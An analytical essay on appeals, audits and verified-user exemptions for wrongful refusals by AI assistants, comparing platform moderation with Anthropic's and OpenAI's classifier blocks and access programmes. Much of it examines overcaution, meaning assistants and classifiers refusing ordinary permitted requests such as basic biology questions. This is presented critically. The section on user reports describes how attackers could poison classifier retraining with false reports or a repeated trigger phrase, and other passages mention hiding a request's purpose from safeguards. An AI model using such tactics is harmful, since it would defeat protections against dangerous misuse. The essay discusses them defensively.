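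Douek also holds that the decisions that matter most come before any individual case. Companies decide what to automate, how sensitive to make a filter and how widely to spread a post, and a reviewer who looks at one removal doesn't see those decisions. The reviewer can also miss a coordinated campaign, because each of its posts may be harmless alone. The point applies even more strongly to assistants, because a developer that sets a wide safety margin has decided thousands of cases in advance, and a reviewer who follows its policy will uphold every one of those decisions.

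Appeals also give a skewed picture of a platform's errors because of who files them. Douek pointed out to Hendrix that the Oversight Board had received twenty times as many appeals from people whose own posts Meta had removed as from people who wanted someone else's post taken down. There is no reason to think Facebook is twenty times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. The imbalance was smaller at Appeals Centre Europe, where about 40 percent of the eligible disputes concerned other people's posts. With assistants, it would be nearly complete. Nobody appeals because a chatbot helped a stranger write malware, so appeals would push a developer towards blocking less and hardly ever towards blocking more.

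The premise that appeals don't make decisions more accurate is the most doubtful. Douek said there was no evidence that they do, and that people who assume a human reviewer will be better should produce some data. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* goes further and warns that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. The arithmetic shows how it could. Suppose reviewers judge nine out of ten cases correctly and receive 100,000 appeals:

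| Appeals with a good case | Errors before review | Errors corrected | New errors made | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

With these reviewers, appeals reduce errors only if more than one appellant in ten is right. In the cartoon case, nearly all were. Appeals therefore reduce errors in only some systems, and a company can make this more likely by discouraging hopeless appeals or by giving reviewers information that the system that made the original decision lacked.

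The last premise is that reviews take money and time. Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022) also summarises Douek as holding that fixing things for individuals can make them worse for the group. Instead of more appeals, Douek proposes that companies publish yearly plans for enforcing their rules, report where their errors occur, and separate enforcement staff from those who work on growth or lobbying. Appeals would remain as "aggregated claims", in which a reviewer examines all the adverse decisions of one kind over a period and looks for a common cause.

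### The case for being heard

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observe that recent American proposals for regulating AI focused on the system as a whole. They argue that individuals should also have a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal tradition that people should get a fair hearing before or after a serious decision about them. On this view, a low average error rate is not an adequate response to someone whose loan or university application an algorithm wrongly rejected.

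They classify possible rights in two ways. The law can set precise rules for a challenge, such as a deadline in days, or a looser standard, such as diligence. It can also focus on procedure or give people substantive grounds on which they are entitled to win. An AI developer that promised a reply within a day would be offering a precise procedural rule. One that promised to answer any question whose answer is in a standard nursing textbook would be offering a substantive right, which the nurse would probably prefer.

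Kaminski and Urban's argument for individual rights is strongest where the decision matters a lot to the person, which is true of an account ban but seldom of a refusal to write a limerick. It contradicts little of what Douek says, because they want these rights in addition to systemic regulation.

In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a reply to Douek in the same law review, Klonick thinks that individual appeals versus plans and audits is a false choice. Klonick agrees that appeals often come too late and offer too little. But individual decisions are part of the system, and their results feed back into the automatic filters, so someone who takes systems seriously ought to keep them. Klonick also doubts that plans and audits would avoid the criticism of being for show, since people who know they are being watched sometimes put on a better performance and hide more.

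Both sides can cite the cartoon as evidence. As Douek would predict, 210 successful appeals did not get the image removed from the bank. Yet those appeals produced the alert and gave Meta the information it needed, although nobody there acted on it for a month. The case that finally got the bank corrected also began with one user's complaint.

### Ten million refusals a day

Suppose an assistant refuses ten million requests a day and users appeal 1 percent of the refusals. The developer would then receive 100,000 appeals a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 5,000 hours, which is a day's work for 625 reviewers working eight hours.

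| Share of refusals reviewed | Minutes each | Reviewers needed each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 625 |
| 1% | 10 | 2,083 |
| 3% | 3 | 1,875 |
| 3% | 10 | 6,250 |
| 100% | 3 | 62,500 |

To keep 625 people on duty seven days a week, the developer would need at least 875 who each work five days. This would be expensive but possible, since Meta has more than 15,000 reviewers. Volume therefore doesn't rule out human appeals if few people use them and the cases are simple.

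Appeals would correct few wrongful refusals. If half of the ten million daily refusals are wrongful, appeals would correct only 100,000 of those five million, or 2 percent, even if every appeal came from a wrongly refused user and succeeded. A change to the AI system that prevented 85 percent of wrongful refusals would spare 4.25 million people a day, most of whom would never have appealed.

Appeals are also an inefficient way to learn about common errors. Twenty-two reviewers could check a random sample of 3,460 refusals in one day and estimate the share that were wrongful to within about two percentage points.

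Sampling can miss rare errors that individual appeals would reveal. Suppose a bug blocks 1,000 people a day who ask about one medicine. A sample of 3,460 from ten million refusals has about a 70 percent chance of containing none of these cases, and if one did turn up, it would look like a stray mistake. But if 1 percent of those affected appeal, the developer gets ten complaints a day about the same medicine. This seems to me the best practical reason for keeping individual appeals, and it doesn't depend on anyone's right to a hearing.

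Grouping the appeals would also reduce the staff time needed. If 80,000 of the 100,000 appeals fell into 500 recurring patterns, and staff spent two hours on each pattern, those appeals would take 1,000 hours. The other 20,000 would take another 1,000 hours at three minutes each, so 250 reviewers could do the day's work instead of 625. Each decision about a pattern could also lead to a repair that helps people who never complained. This process would be very close to Douek's aggregated claims, and it would use the individual complaints that Kaminski and Urban want to protect.

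### Fable 5's biology block

Anthropic handled biology questions in the opposite way to the cartoon case. It repaired the system but, as far as its announcements show, did nothing about individual blocks.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it acknowledged that it had deliberately made the safeguards stricter than ideal. They blocked almost everything in biology. ifeng's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026) relays tests by The Verge, in which Fable would not describe a cell membrane or explain mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, the causes of hay fever or how asthma drugs work. It sometimes answered "What is DNA". The older Opus 4.8 answered nearly all the blocked questions in full. The safeguards were noticeably looser in chemistry and cybersecurity, and Fable gave a brief account of TNT, though not of how to make it. According to The News International's *Why Anthropic’s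 Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026), only paying subscribers could use the model.

Anthropic made the block broad for two reasons. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, and in biology, dangerous work and useful work can look the same. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic could have held the model back until it had a more precise classifier, but it estimated that this would have delayed everyone by weeks or months. The decision was defensible because biologists could keep using the older models.

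Over the following weeks Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate blocked content from allowed content, and described harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier on them. The rules had to change before the retraining because a classifier learns from examples labelled according to those rules. If the rules put mitochondria off limits, more training will only make the classifier better at blocking that topic.

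The new version reached Anthropic's own products on August 6, with other companies' cloud services to follow. The next day Anthropic reported that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85 percent in its testing. Everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly get through.

Anthropic published almost nothing about how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. It verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no miss rate from before or after the change. The 85 percent reduction in blocked requests doesn't measure this, since switching the classifier off would have produced a 100 percent reduction. Suppose the old classifier blocked 10,000 biology requests, 100 of them harmful, and the new one blocks 1,500. The reduction is 85 percent whether those 1,500 include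 all 100 harmful requests or only 60.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from a better classifier. Anthropic says the new one is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, and its diagram shows the boundary moving to block less of the safety margin. Narrowing the margin usually reduces safety, while better discrimination does not. A developer that publishes one error rate, whether for harmless requests blocked or harmful requests allowed, should publish the other, or at least let an outside auditor see it.

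The remaining block is large. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that virology and toxicology stayed off limits, and Anthropic's list adds molecular design and drug design. These requests now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development, and it proposes to serve those users by verifying who they are.

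The block now also applies to Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 has roughly the same biology safeguards as Opus 4.8, but the more capable Opus 5.5 has classifiers similar to Fable 5's and falls back to Opus 5. A toxicologist who found Opus adequate in August could therefore run into the old problem again after upgrading. Developers who tie safeguards to a model's abilities will have to repeat some of this repair work as their models improve.

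### User reports as training data

Anthropic invites users to report wrongful blocks and says that the reports help it narrow the safeguards. It doesn't describe the procedure, but the obvious one starts with a reviewer comparing the reported request with the written rules. If the rules allow the request, the developer adds it to the training data as an example of something to let through, perhaps along with versions in other wordings and languages. The developer then retrains the classifier, tests it on harmful requests that were not in the training data, and releases it if it misses no more of them than the old version did.

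One person's complaint can repair the system in this way, but the people who complain are not typical of everyone who is wrongly blocked. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 10,000 programmers and 10,000 nurses in a month. If 5 percent of the programmers and 0.5 percent of the nurses report it, the developer receives 500 reports from programmers and 50 from nurses. A classifier retrained on those reports would improve mostly for programmers, even though just as many nurses were wrongly blocked. To correct for this, the developer can use a random sample of blocks to find where the problem is biggest, and use the reports to find errors that the sample missed.

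Some reports will be dishonest. An attacker with many accounts could report dangerous requests as innocent and hope that a tired reviewer agrees. A subtler attacker would submit hundreds of harmless questions, all containing the same odd phrase. Every label would be correct, but the classifier might learn that the phrase is a sign of innocence, and the attacker could then add it to a request for something lethal. Attackers could also report the harmless-looking pieces of a dangerous project one at a time.

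So a developer should use a report as a reason to review the request, never as a training label. It can limit how many reports from one account or group of linked accounts enter the training data, and have reviewers judge requests without knowing who reported them. Before each release, it can also test whether adding phrases common in the reports to harmful requests makes the model more likely to answer them. These precautions slow the repair, but the delay matters little for a question about asthma inhalers if the developer can also correct the individual case.

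### Who pays for a block

Anthropic charges for some blocked requests and not for others. The rules in Anthropic's help pages, which are the same for Fable and for the newer Opus models, work out as follows:

| What happens | What the user pays |
|---|---|
| A biology, frontier-AI or reasoning-extraction classifier blocks the request before any output | The refused request |
| Another classifier, such as the one for cybersecurity, blocks it before any output | Nothing |
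| A classifier cuts the answer off midway | The input and the text produced up to that point |
| A weaker model answers instead | That answer too, at the weaker model's rates, less a credit |

The credit covers the added cost of switching models during a long conversation. A model can reuse work it has already done on earlier messages, which is cheaper than processing them again. The fallback model hasn't done that work, so it has to process the whole conversation, and Anthropic compensates for this "cache miss". Users get the credit whether or not the block was right, and the help pages don't mention a refund for users blocked by mistake.

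The charge for refusals is meant to deter attackers, and Anthropic applies it only in the categories where it finds the fewest false positives. But if Anthropic counts false positives as it did in its September system card, excluding every request it means to block, then refusing such a request from a toxicologist doing legitimate research does not count as a false positive, and the toxicologist pays for each refusal.

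A refund after a confirmed mistake would deal with most of this. Attackers would still pay, because a reviewer would not confirm their requests as harmless, and the developer would have a small financial reason to reduce its errors. Refunds would be harder to arrange for deliberate blocks inside the safety margin. That precaution benefits the developer and burdens the user, so it would be fairer not to charge for those blocks either.

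The price of the request is often the smallest part of the user's loss. If a classifier stops a long programming task near the end, the user may lose an afternoon's work, and developers are unlikely to pay for that. But a developer could let the user resume from the last good step, which would be worth more than a few cents of credit.

A block might also count against the user later. Anthropic is working on adding "a range of account trust signals" to its Opus safeguards, but does not list them. If they include earlier blocks, a wrongly blocked biologist could face stricter treatment without knowing why. Correcting the mistake would then also require removing the block from the account's record, as Meta removed the strikes over the cartoon.

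### Matching refusals to remedies

A developer can't give every refusal a human review, and most don't need one. It could sort refusals by whether a second try fixes the problem, whether the problem keeps recurring, and how much the user stands to lose. Some cases belong in two categories. If the nurse's painkiller question is refused on every shift, the nurse needs an answer within a minute or so, and the developer needs to find out how its toxicology rule affects hospital users.

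| Kind of refusal | Example | Remedy for the user | Remedy for the rule or system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial and retriable | A model declines to write a limerick, then writes it on the next try | Retry or reword; no appeal needed | Count such cases in a random sample and retrain if they are common |
| Recurring | A classifier blocks "hello!" in session after session | A working answer and the name of whatever triggered the block | Group similar reports, review the pattern after a few confirmed mistakes, and set a deadline for the repair |
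| Costly to the user | A classifier stops a long paid task near the end | A fast second look, a refund if the block was wrong, and a way to resume the work | Check whether the same trigger spoils other people's tasks |
| Account loss | A developer bans a researcher over a series of flagged prompts | Review by a person, with reasons; if the ban was wrong, the account, its data and its good standing back, and a refund for the time lost | Recheck other bans made on the same ground, including those nobody appealed |

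## Exemptions for verified users

All the remedies so far start after a system has wrongly blocked someone. A company can also prevent some mistakes by exempting a particular user from a rule that still applies to everyone else. An exemption depends on whether the company trusts the user, so nobody has to review a past decision, as they would on appeal. A security engineer who gets an exemption may never find out whether last week's blocks were mistakes.

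### Meta's cross-check

Meta built a programme called cross-check to avoid mistakenly removing posts from prominent accounts. Meta usually removed an ordinary user's post as soon as its systems classified it as a violation. If the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up while more people reviewed it. The lists included politicians, celebrities, news organisations and Meta's business partners. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, from leaked documents, that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020.

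Meta then asked the Oversight Board for an opinion, which the Board published in December 2022. The Board accepted that Meta had a real problem, because it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day and even 99 percent accuracy would have meant a million daily mistakes. But reviewing a listed user's post took more than five days on average, with posts from the United States taking about 12 days and those from Afghanistan and Syria taking 17. Posts get most of their views early, so a harmful one had usually done its damage before Meta decided.

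The Board also found that Meta did not track whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its ordinary ones. Meta therefore couldn't show that the programme prevented mistakes, which was its purpose. The Board concluded that cross-check seemed designed more to satisfy business interests than to protect important speech.

Meta's Oversight Board made 32 recommendations, including that Meta handle business partners separately from people whose speech matters for human rights, publish the criteria for protection, let people who met them apply, and hide the most serious violations during review. In March 2023 Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the recommendations in full or in part. It refused to label protected accounts publicly, arguing that labels would make them targets. Meta had also added a second track, in which software could select any user's post for extra review, for instance if the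 subject was sensitive or many people would see it. The second track is fairer because an unknown person's post can qualify.

AI developers have avoided some of cross-check's faults. Users apply openly for exemptions, and at least for cybersecurity the developers publish their criteria. But a developer can't copy cross-check's method, because it can't take back an answer after a five-day review. It has to decide beforehand how much to trust the user.

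### Anthropic's programme for security work

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules for security professionals who want fewer blocks. Approval doesn't loosen the safeguards on Fable. It gives the user access to Mythos 5.2, Fable's counterpart for vetted users, and to less restricted versions of recent Opus and Sonnet models. Since October 2026 there have been three tiers:

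| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

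An individual needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and confirms that it uses certain security controls. These controls matter because an attacker who steals an approved account also gets its exemption.

Red Team Access requires evidence of competence. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation, membership of an international body for incident-response teams, or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm with none of these can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access.

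Some activities stay prohibited in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and election interference. Approval does not affect the biology safeguards. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the default period is 30 days. Organisations that already had an exemption from retention can generally keep it.

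A rejected applicant can keep any lower tier they qualified for and apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic describes no other way to challenge a rejection and doesn't promise to give reasons. It can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic lets users appeal account bans, but a user who loses only the exemption hasn't had their account banned.

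Approved users can still be wrongly blocked, sometimes for administrative reasons. Approval covers one organisation's account, so an engineer who logs in through another will still be blocked. If a company in one of the two upper tiers exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose access until it is back within the limit. Adding one user too many could therefore interrupt the work of 75 people.

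For other mistakes, approved users have had something close to an appeal against a single block. Anthropic's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which a recipient posted online in September 2026, links to a form for reporting false positives. It says Anthropic's team "will review the specific block", but it doesn't set a deadline or promise to release the blocked answer. Even so, this is more than the feedback button gives everyone else.

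### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak Access. The company divides it into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attacks and exploit development. Only organisations can apply for Red, which also includes models specialised for security. The work must be on systems the user owns or has explicit permission to test.

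For individuals, the two companies' entry tiers compare as follows:

| | Anthropic, Defense Access | OpenAI, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government photo ID, possibly a selfie | Identity check; must be 18 or over |
| Account security | Multi-factor authentication | A physical security key and a second secure way to sign in |
| Newest general models with fewer blocks | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
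| Data | Retention required | The account's existing retention settings still apply |
| After a rejection | Apply again after seven days | Try again if the system offers it |

Daybreak Blue doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models. A Blue user who chooses GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same safeguards as everyone else, so the user has to choose between the strongest model and the exemption. Even on supported models, Daybreak is off by default in OpenAI's programming app. This sensibly limits the exemption to work that needs it, but a user who forgets to turn it on may think an ordinary block is a mistake.

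An applicant OpenAI turns down has little recourse. The company says its support staff can't override a verification decision or give details about the checks behind it. Without knowing whether the problem was a blurred photo or something more serious, the applicant can't do much to fix it.

OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification system by removing access from the affected Daybreak Blue users. It apologised and told them to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI may have had good reason to recheck people it had not verified properly, but some of them were presumably genuine defenders who had to reapply because of an error that OpenAI admits was its own. It could have given them a grace period, at least for lower-risk work.

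An approved user who hits an unexpected block can contact support with the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task. OpenAI doesn't say how long a reply takes.

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, companies that use OpenAI's specialised security models through its programming interface may also have their access temporarily suspended if their traffic looks suspicious enough. The suspension can apply to the entire organisation if the company hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier. If it has, OpenAI can suspend the individual user instead, after human review and warnings. Anyone who thinks the suspension is a mistake can ask support to lift it before "the 7-day period ends", but a successful appeal helps little if support takes six days to answer.

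Neither company appears to publish how many people apply, how many it approves or how long applicants actually wait. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* reported an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic has announced an expansion of Project Glasswing, its earlier access scheme for security work, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The schemes have grown, but nobody can calculate a rejection rate without the number of applications. Meta failed to measure whether cross-check worked, and AI developers could avoid the same mistake by publishing rejections, waiting times and the share of blocks on approved users that were wrongful.

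### Biology

Exemptions are much harder to get in biology. When Anthropic kept its block on professional biology research in August 2026, it was setting up an access programme with the US government. It had just enrolled the first participants, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. Life scientists can now apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's page for the model gives the same default retention period as for security work, but doesn't list the evidence an applicant needs, the subjects that stay blocked, or any way to contest a rejection.

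OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI assesses them partly on their biosafety and security controls. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, so it knows that some of the people it leaves out have good reasons to ask for access.

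Neither programme obviously fits the nurse with the painkiller question, because both are for research and a nurse on a ward isn't doing research. The nurse has to rely on the developer to improve the classifier, as Anthropic did in August.

### Adults mistaken for minors

OpenAI's age prediction can make a different kind of mistake by classifying an adult as a minor. In January 2026 the company began using a model to estimate whether a ChatGPT user was under 18, based on signals such as account age, active hours and stated age. If the model classifies a user as probably a minor, ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence and sexual role play. Misclassified adults can regain full access by proving their age with a selfie through Persona, an outside identity-checking company.

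Age verification is partly an appeal, because it corrects a specific mistake about the user, and partly an exemption, because the correction carries over to later conversations. It is also simpler than verifying a profession. An identity document can't prove that a virologist has good intentions, but whether someone is over 18 is a yes-or-no question with a standard way to prove the answer.

The adult still has to send a picture of their face to another company to correct OpenAI's mistake. That seems tolerable for restoring a few restricted subjects, as long as the person can keep using the rest of ChatGPT without sending one.

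### Why developers want to know who is asking

Developers reply that they have to ask about identity because an honest user and an attacker can send the same words, as with the biology questions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to fix the code or break into it.

Identity helps by changing the odds. Suppose a developer receives 100,000 such requests, 2,000 of them from attackers, and most of the honest security professionals have gone through verification:

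| Who sent the request | Requests | From attackers | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified users | 60,000 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Everyone else | 40,000 | 1,990 | 5% |
| All users | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |

Suppose 98,000 honest people and 2,000 attackers send requests to a developer. If the developer answers only verified users, it helps 59,990 of the honest people and 10 of the attackers. Without verification, it would have to answer everyone or refuse everyone. These numbers are invented, but the argument holds as long as attackers find it much harder than honest people to get verified.

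The same table shows that verification puts everyone else at a disadvantage. Before verification, 2 percent of requests came from attackers. Among users who remain unverified, the share is 5 percent, although their behavior hasn't changed. The developer has a stronger reason to block the 38,010 honest requests in that group, and may feel less pressure to let them through because professionals can apply for an exemption.

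Verifying who someone is also can't show what they will do. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes researchers who tried to hide the purpose of their work from Claude's safeguards. Some requests came through a platform used by virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions, so checking credentials might not have stopped them. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its identity checks won't prevent all misuse. These limits are a fair argument for continuing to monitor approved users and for keeping some subjects blocked for everyone.

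### Who gets left out

An early-career security researcher with no publications, certifications or public credits could get Defense Access with an ID and a clear description of their work, because it doesn't formally require a public record. An employer can also cover junior staff under its own approval. But neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that allows offensive testing, so a researcher with no employer can't apply. Asking for more evidence before allowing riskier work is reasonable, but a newcomer may need to do that work to build up the evidence. Developers could let an established researcher or an open-source project vouch for a newcomer, with access limited to one task for a few weeks.

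The same person would be worse off in biology. A postdoctoral researcher at a small university without an OpenAI service agreement cannot join OpenAI's programme, however good their record is.

Suppose a hospital has been hit by ransomware and its security team wants help analysing the malware. OpenAI can't approve the hospital if Daybreak isn't available in its country, even with better evidence. Anthropic doesn't publish a list of excluded countries for its cyber programme, but according to the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police.

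A government could compel a hospital to hand over its account. But that risk has nothing to do with the hospital's conduct, and the hospital may need help more than a rich company with a large security team. The general models will still help it patch known flaws. Anthropic also lets approved firms do security work for customers who receive a finished report but never use the model. If it allowed this for hospitals in excluded countries, they could get the analysis without an account that their government could seize.

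Even an eligible hospital might hesitate over the terms. OpenAI requires approved organisations to cover third parties' claims if someone misuses their access credentials, and removes the usual limits on their liability. A bank's lawyers can assess that risk, but a small clinic may decide it can't afford the legal review. The price of access is a lesser obstacle for some, because OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to request subsidised access.

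The user who won't show identity documents is the hardest case of the three. Some security researchers work under pseudonyms because criminals or governments threaten them. Others may have documents that don't match the name they use, or may not trust an AI company with a copy of their passport. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* notes that Daybreak applicants must share "extended personally identifying information", which is what these users need to protect.

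A developer can't give the same exemption to users who don't show identity documents without losing most of what verification achieves, since attackers would also decline to show them. It could accept other proof for less dangerous work. For example, a pseudonymous researcher with years of public bug reports could prove they control the account that posted them without revealing who they are. OpenAI acknowledged early on that its programme might not suit everyone, and said it planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases. That plan would help people without documents more than any new form of ID, because a user whose ordinary request goes through doesn't need an exemption.

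Exemptions can also make the remaining errors harder to see. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 10,000 security requests a month, 6,000 from professionals and 4,000 from students and hobbyists. If 5 percent of the professionals' blocks and 0.5 percent of the others lead to a report, the developer receives 300 reports from professionals and 20 from everyone else. Exempting all the professionals would cut wrongful blocks by 60 percent but reports by 94 percent, leaving 4,000 wrongful blocks a month and only 20 reports. The developer's audits should therefore sample unverified users' blocks separately.

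## Where the comparison fails

Much of the case for notices, appeals and audits at AI companies rests on what happened at platforms. The comparison is already common in research, and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) makes it in its title. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, who sits on the Oversight Board and worked on its test of ten models, writes that two decades of social media and search show why companies should deal with harms to human rights before they happen.

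Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Platforms and AI developers both make automated decisions in huge numbers, and both wrongly block permitted items without knowing which ones.
2. On platforms, notices, appeals, audits and outside review exposed or corrected some of these mistakes.
3. The features that made those channels work on platforms are also present in AI assistants.
4. So AI developers should adopt the same channels.

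The first two steps are fairly safe. Both kinds of company admit to false positives, and YouTube alone restored 161,000 videos on appeal in one quarter of 2020. The third step is much weaker, partly because the channels have different requirements. An audit needs a record of decisions and somebody to check it. An appeal also needs a user who knows about the decision and something worth restoring. A difference between posts and answers can therefore defeat the case for appeals without weakening the case for audits.

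### An answer that was never written

Meta can restore a photo it removed by mistake because the photo still exists. An assistant that wrongly refuses a question has no answer to restore, so a successful appeal can only produce a new one.

Suppose a charity worker asks an assistant on Monday to help draft a response to a public consultation on needle exchanges. The consultation closes at noon on Tuesday. The assistant wrongly refuses because the request mentions injecting heroin, and the worker appeals. A week after the deadline, a reviewer agrees that the refusal was a mistake. The assistant then writes an excellent response, but officials will not read it because the consultation has closed.

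The developer would count this in its statistics as a successful appeal, although the charity got nothing from it. The Czech photographer waited about three months for Facebook to restore a picture, but people could still look at it afterwards. Some posts do go out of date quickly, such as an announcement of a Saturday protest. But posts often keep some value for months, while people usually ask an assistant for something they need now.

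Reviewing a refusal is also harder than reviewing a post. A content moderator can compare the post with the rules, but someone reviewing a refusal has only the question, which could get a harmless answer or a dangerously detailed one. The reviewer may have to get the model to write the answer, and then read it, before judging whether the refusal was wrong.

This means reinstatement can't be the main remedy for a refusal unless the review takes minutes. It is still worth finding out why the refusal happened, because if the developer fixes whatever made the word "heroin" trigger it, the late ruling can help the next charity.

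### Decisions that change on a second try

An appeal normally concerns one decision, but a model can refuse a question at ten o'clock and answer it at five past.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, while varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the text is. Each model treated between 18 and 28 percent of the prompts differently from run to run. In a closer analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 89 percent of copyright-related prompts were unstable, compared with none of the self-harm prompts. Larsen suggests that models are inconsistent where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear. If so, borderline harmless requests should be unstable too, though the experiment didn't test any.

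With harmless prompts, as Jordan found by retrying them, most refusals are stable, but a reviewer can't assume that any particular one is.

Suppose a model refuses a question 30 percent of the time. A reviewer who tries it once has a 70 percent chance of getting an answer and closing the case as solved. With five tries, the chance of seeing no refusal is still 17 percent, and with ten it falls to 3 percent. It makes more sense to review how often the model refuses the question, because a ruling on one user's unlucky attempt is a poor guide to what the next user will get.

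Classifier blocks are easier to review than refusals a model generates. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes these refusals from error messages and canned replies, which it assumes come directly from a moderation rule. Such a block usually recurs on the same text, so a reviewer has a definite decision to uphold or reverse.

Because a model's refusals are unstable, a ruling on one refusal can't settle how the model will treat the same question later. This instability strengthens the case for repeated testing and does little to weaken the case for appeals against classifier blocks.

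### Private conversations

A post is usually visible to other people before a platform removes it. Followers may notice that it is gone, a journalist can ask about it, and the Oversight Board can publish a decision describing it. But only the user sees an assistant's refusal, and a reviewer can judge it only by reading a conversation the user may have thought was private.

OpenAI asks people who report repeated wrongful blocks to send support "a brief, redacted description of the task" and to leave out proprietary data. This protects the user, but the reviewer then has to rely on a summary written by the person who wants the block lifted, and that summary may omit the details that triggered the block.

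The user's consent solves some of the privacy problem, since nobody has to appeal. But a lawyer who pastes in a client's letter can't consent for the client, and a nurse can't consent for a patient. Developers could let a model do the first review and show the text to a human reviewer only if the user agrees.

The Board has built public case law from posts, but conversations with an AI are private, so a similar record of refusals could include only cases where the user agrees to publication or somebody can rewrite the case with invented details. Developers can still publish totals and hear appeals that users choose to bring. Privacy also gives developers a reason to look for mistakes themselves, because outsiders have few chances to notice them.

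### Whose speech it is

A platform mostly carries what other people say, whereas an assistant's answer comes from a model the developer trained and is arguably the developer's own speech. A newspaper that declines to print an essay hasn't wronged its author the way a phone company would by cutting off a call.

El Touny notes that US law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, while courts have debated whether language models count as "content providers". A developer that may be liable for a harmful answer but never for a refusal has a reason to refuse too often. This difference between platforms and developers weakens the user's claim to an answer, and it also makes wrongful refusals more likely.

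An assistant's answer isn't always the developer's speech in any meaningful sense. If a user asks an assistant to translate a letter, the translation expresses the user's thoughts. The protest flyers in the Oversight Board's study are a mixed case, because the model would write the text but the protester would hand out the flyers. Suzor regards such refusals as a restriction on users' freedom of expression, which seems right for the person who wanted the flyer, even if the developer is also free not to write it.

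A general right to have one's speech restored doesn't carry over to assistants, but a weaker claim does. Regardless of who the speaker is, a company that publishes a policy on what its assistant will answer, and sells the assistant on those terms, owes customers some way to point out when the company hasn't followed that policy.

### Releases that nobody can undo

If Meta wrongly restores an abusive post, it can take the post down again an hour later. Some people will have seen it, but the damage is usually limited. An assistant can't take back an answer that a user has copied, and a few answers could help someone kill a great many people.

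Suppose a vaccine researcher asks how to make a dangerous pathogen grow better, and a classifier blocks the question. The researcher appeals with an explanation and a university address. The explanation is true, and the reviewer believes it. If the appeal succeeds, the developer will send out instructions that would be just as useful to an attacker, who could get them by stealing the researcher's account or inventing the same story.

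As an invented example, suppose the developer gets 10,000 such appeals a year, ten of them from attackers, and its reviewers catch nine of the ten, so one attacker gets the instructions. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that this leads to an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Refusing all the appeals would prevent those deaths, but 9,990 researchers would have to get help elsewhere. If an attack would kill a thousand people instead, the expected toll would be one death a year, and the choice would be much less obvious. So the objection is very strong for a few subjects and weak for most others.

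Attackers can also use appeals of any kind to learn where a safeguard's limits are.

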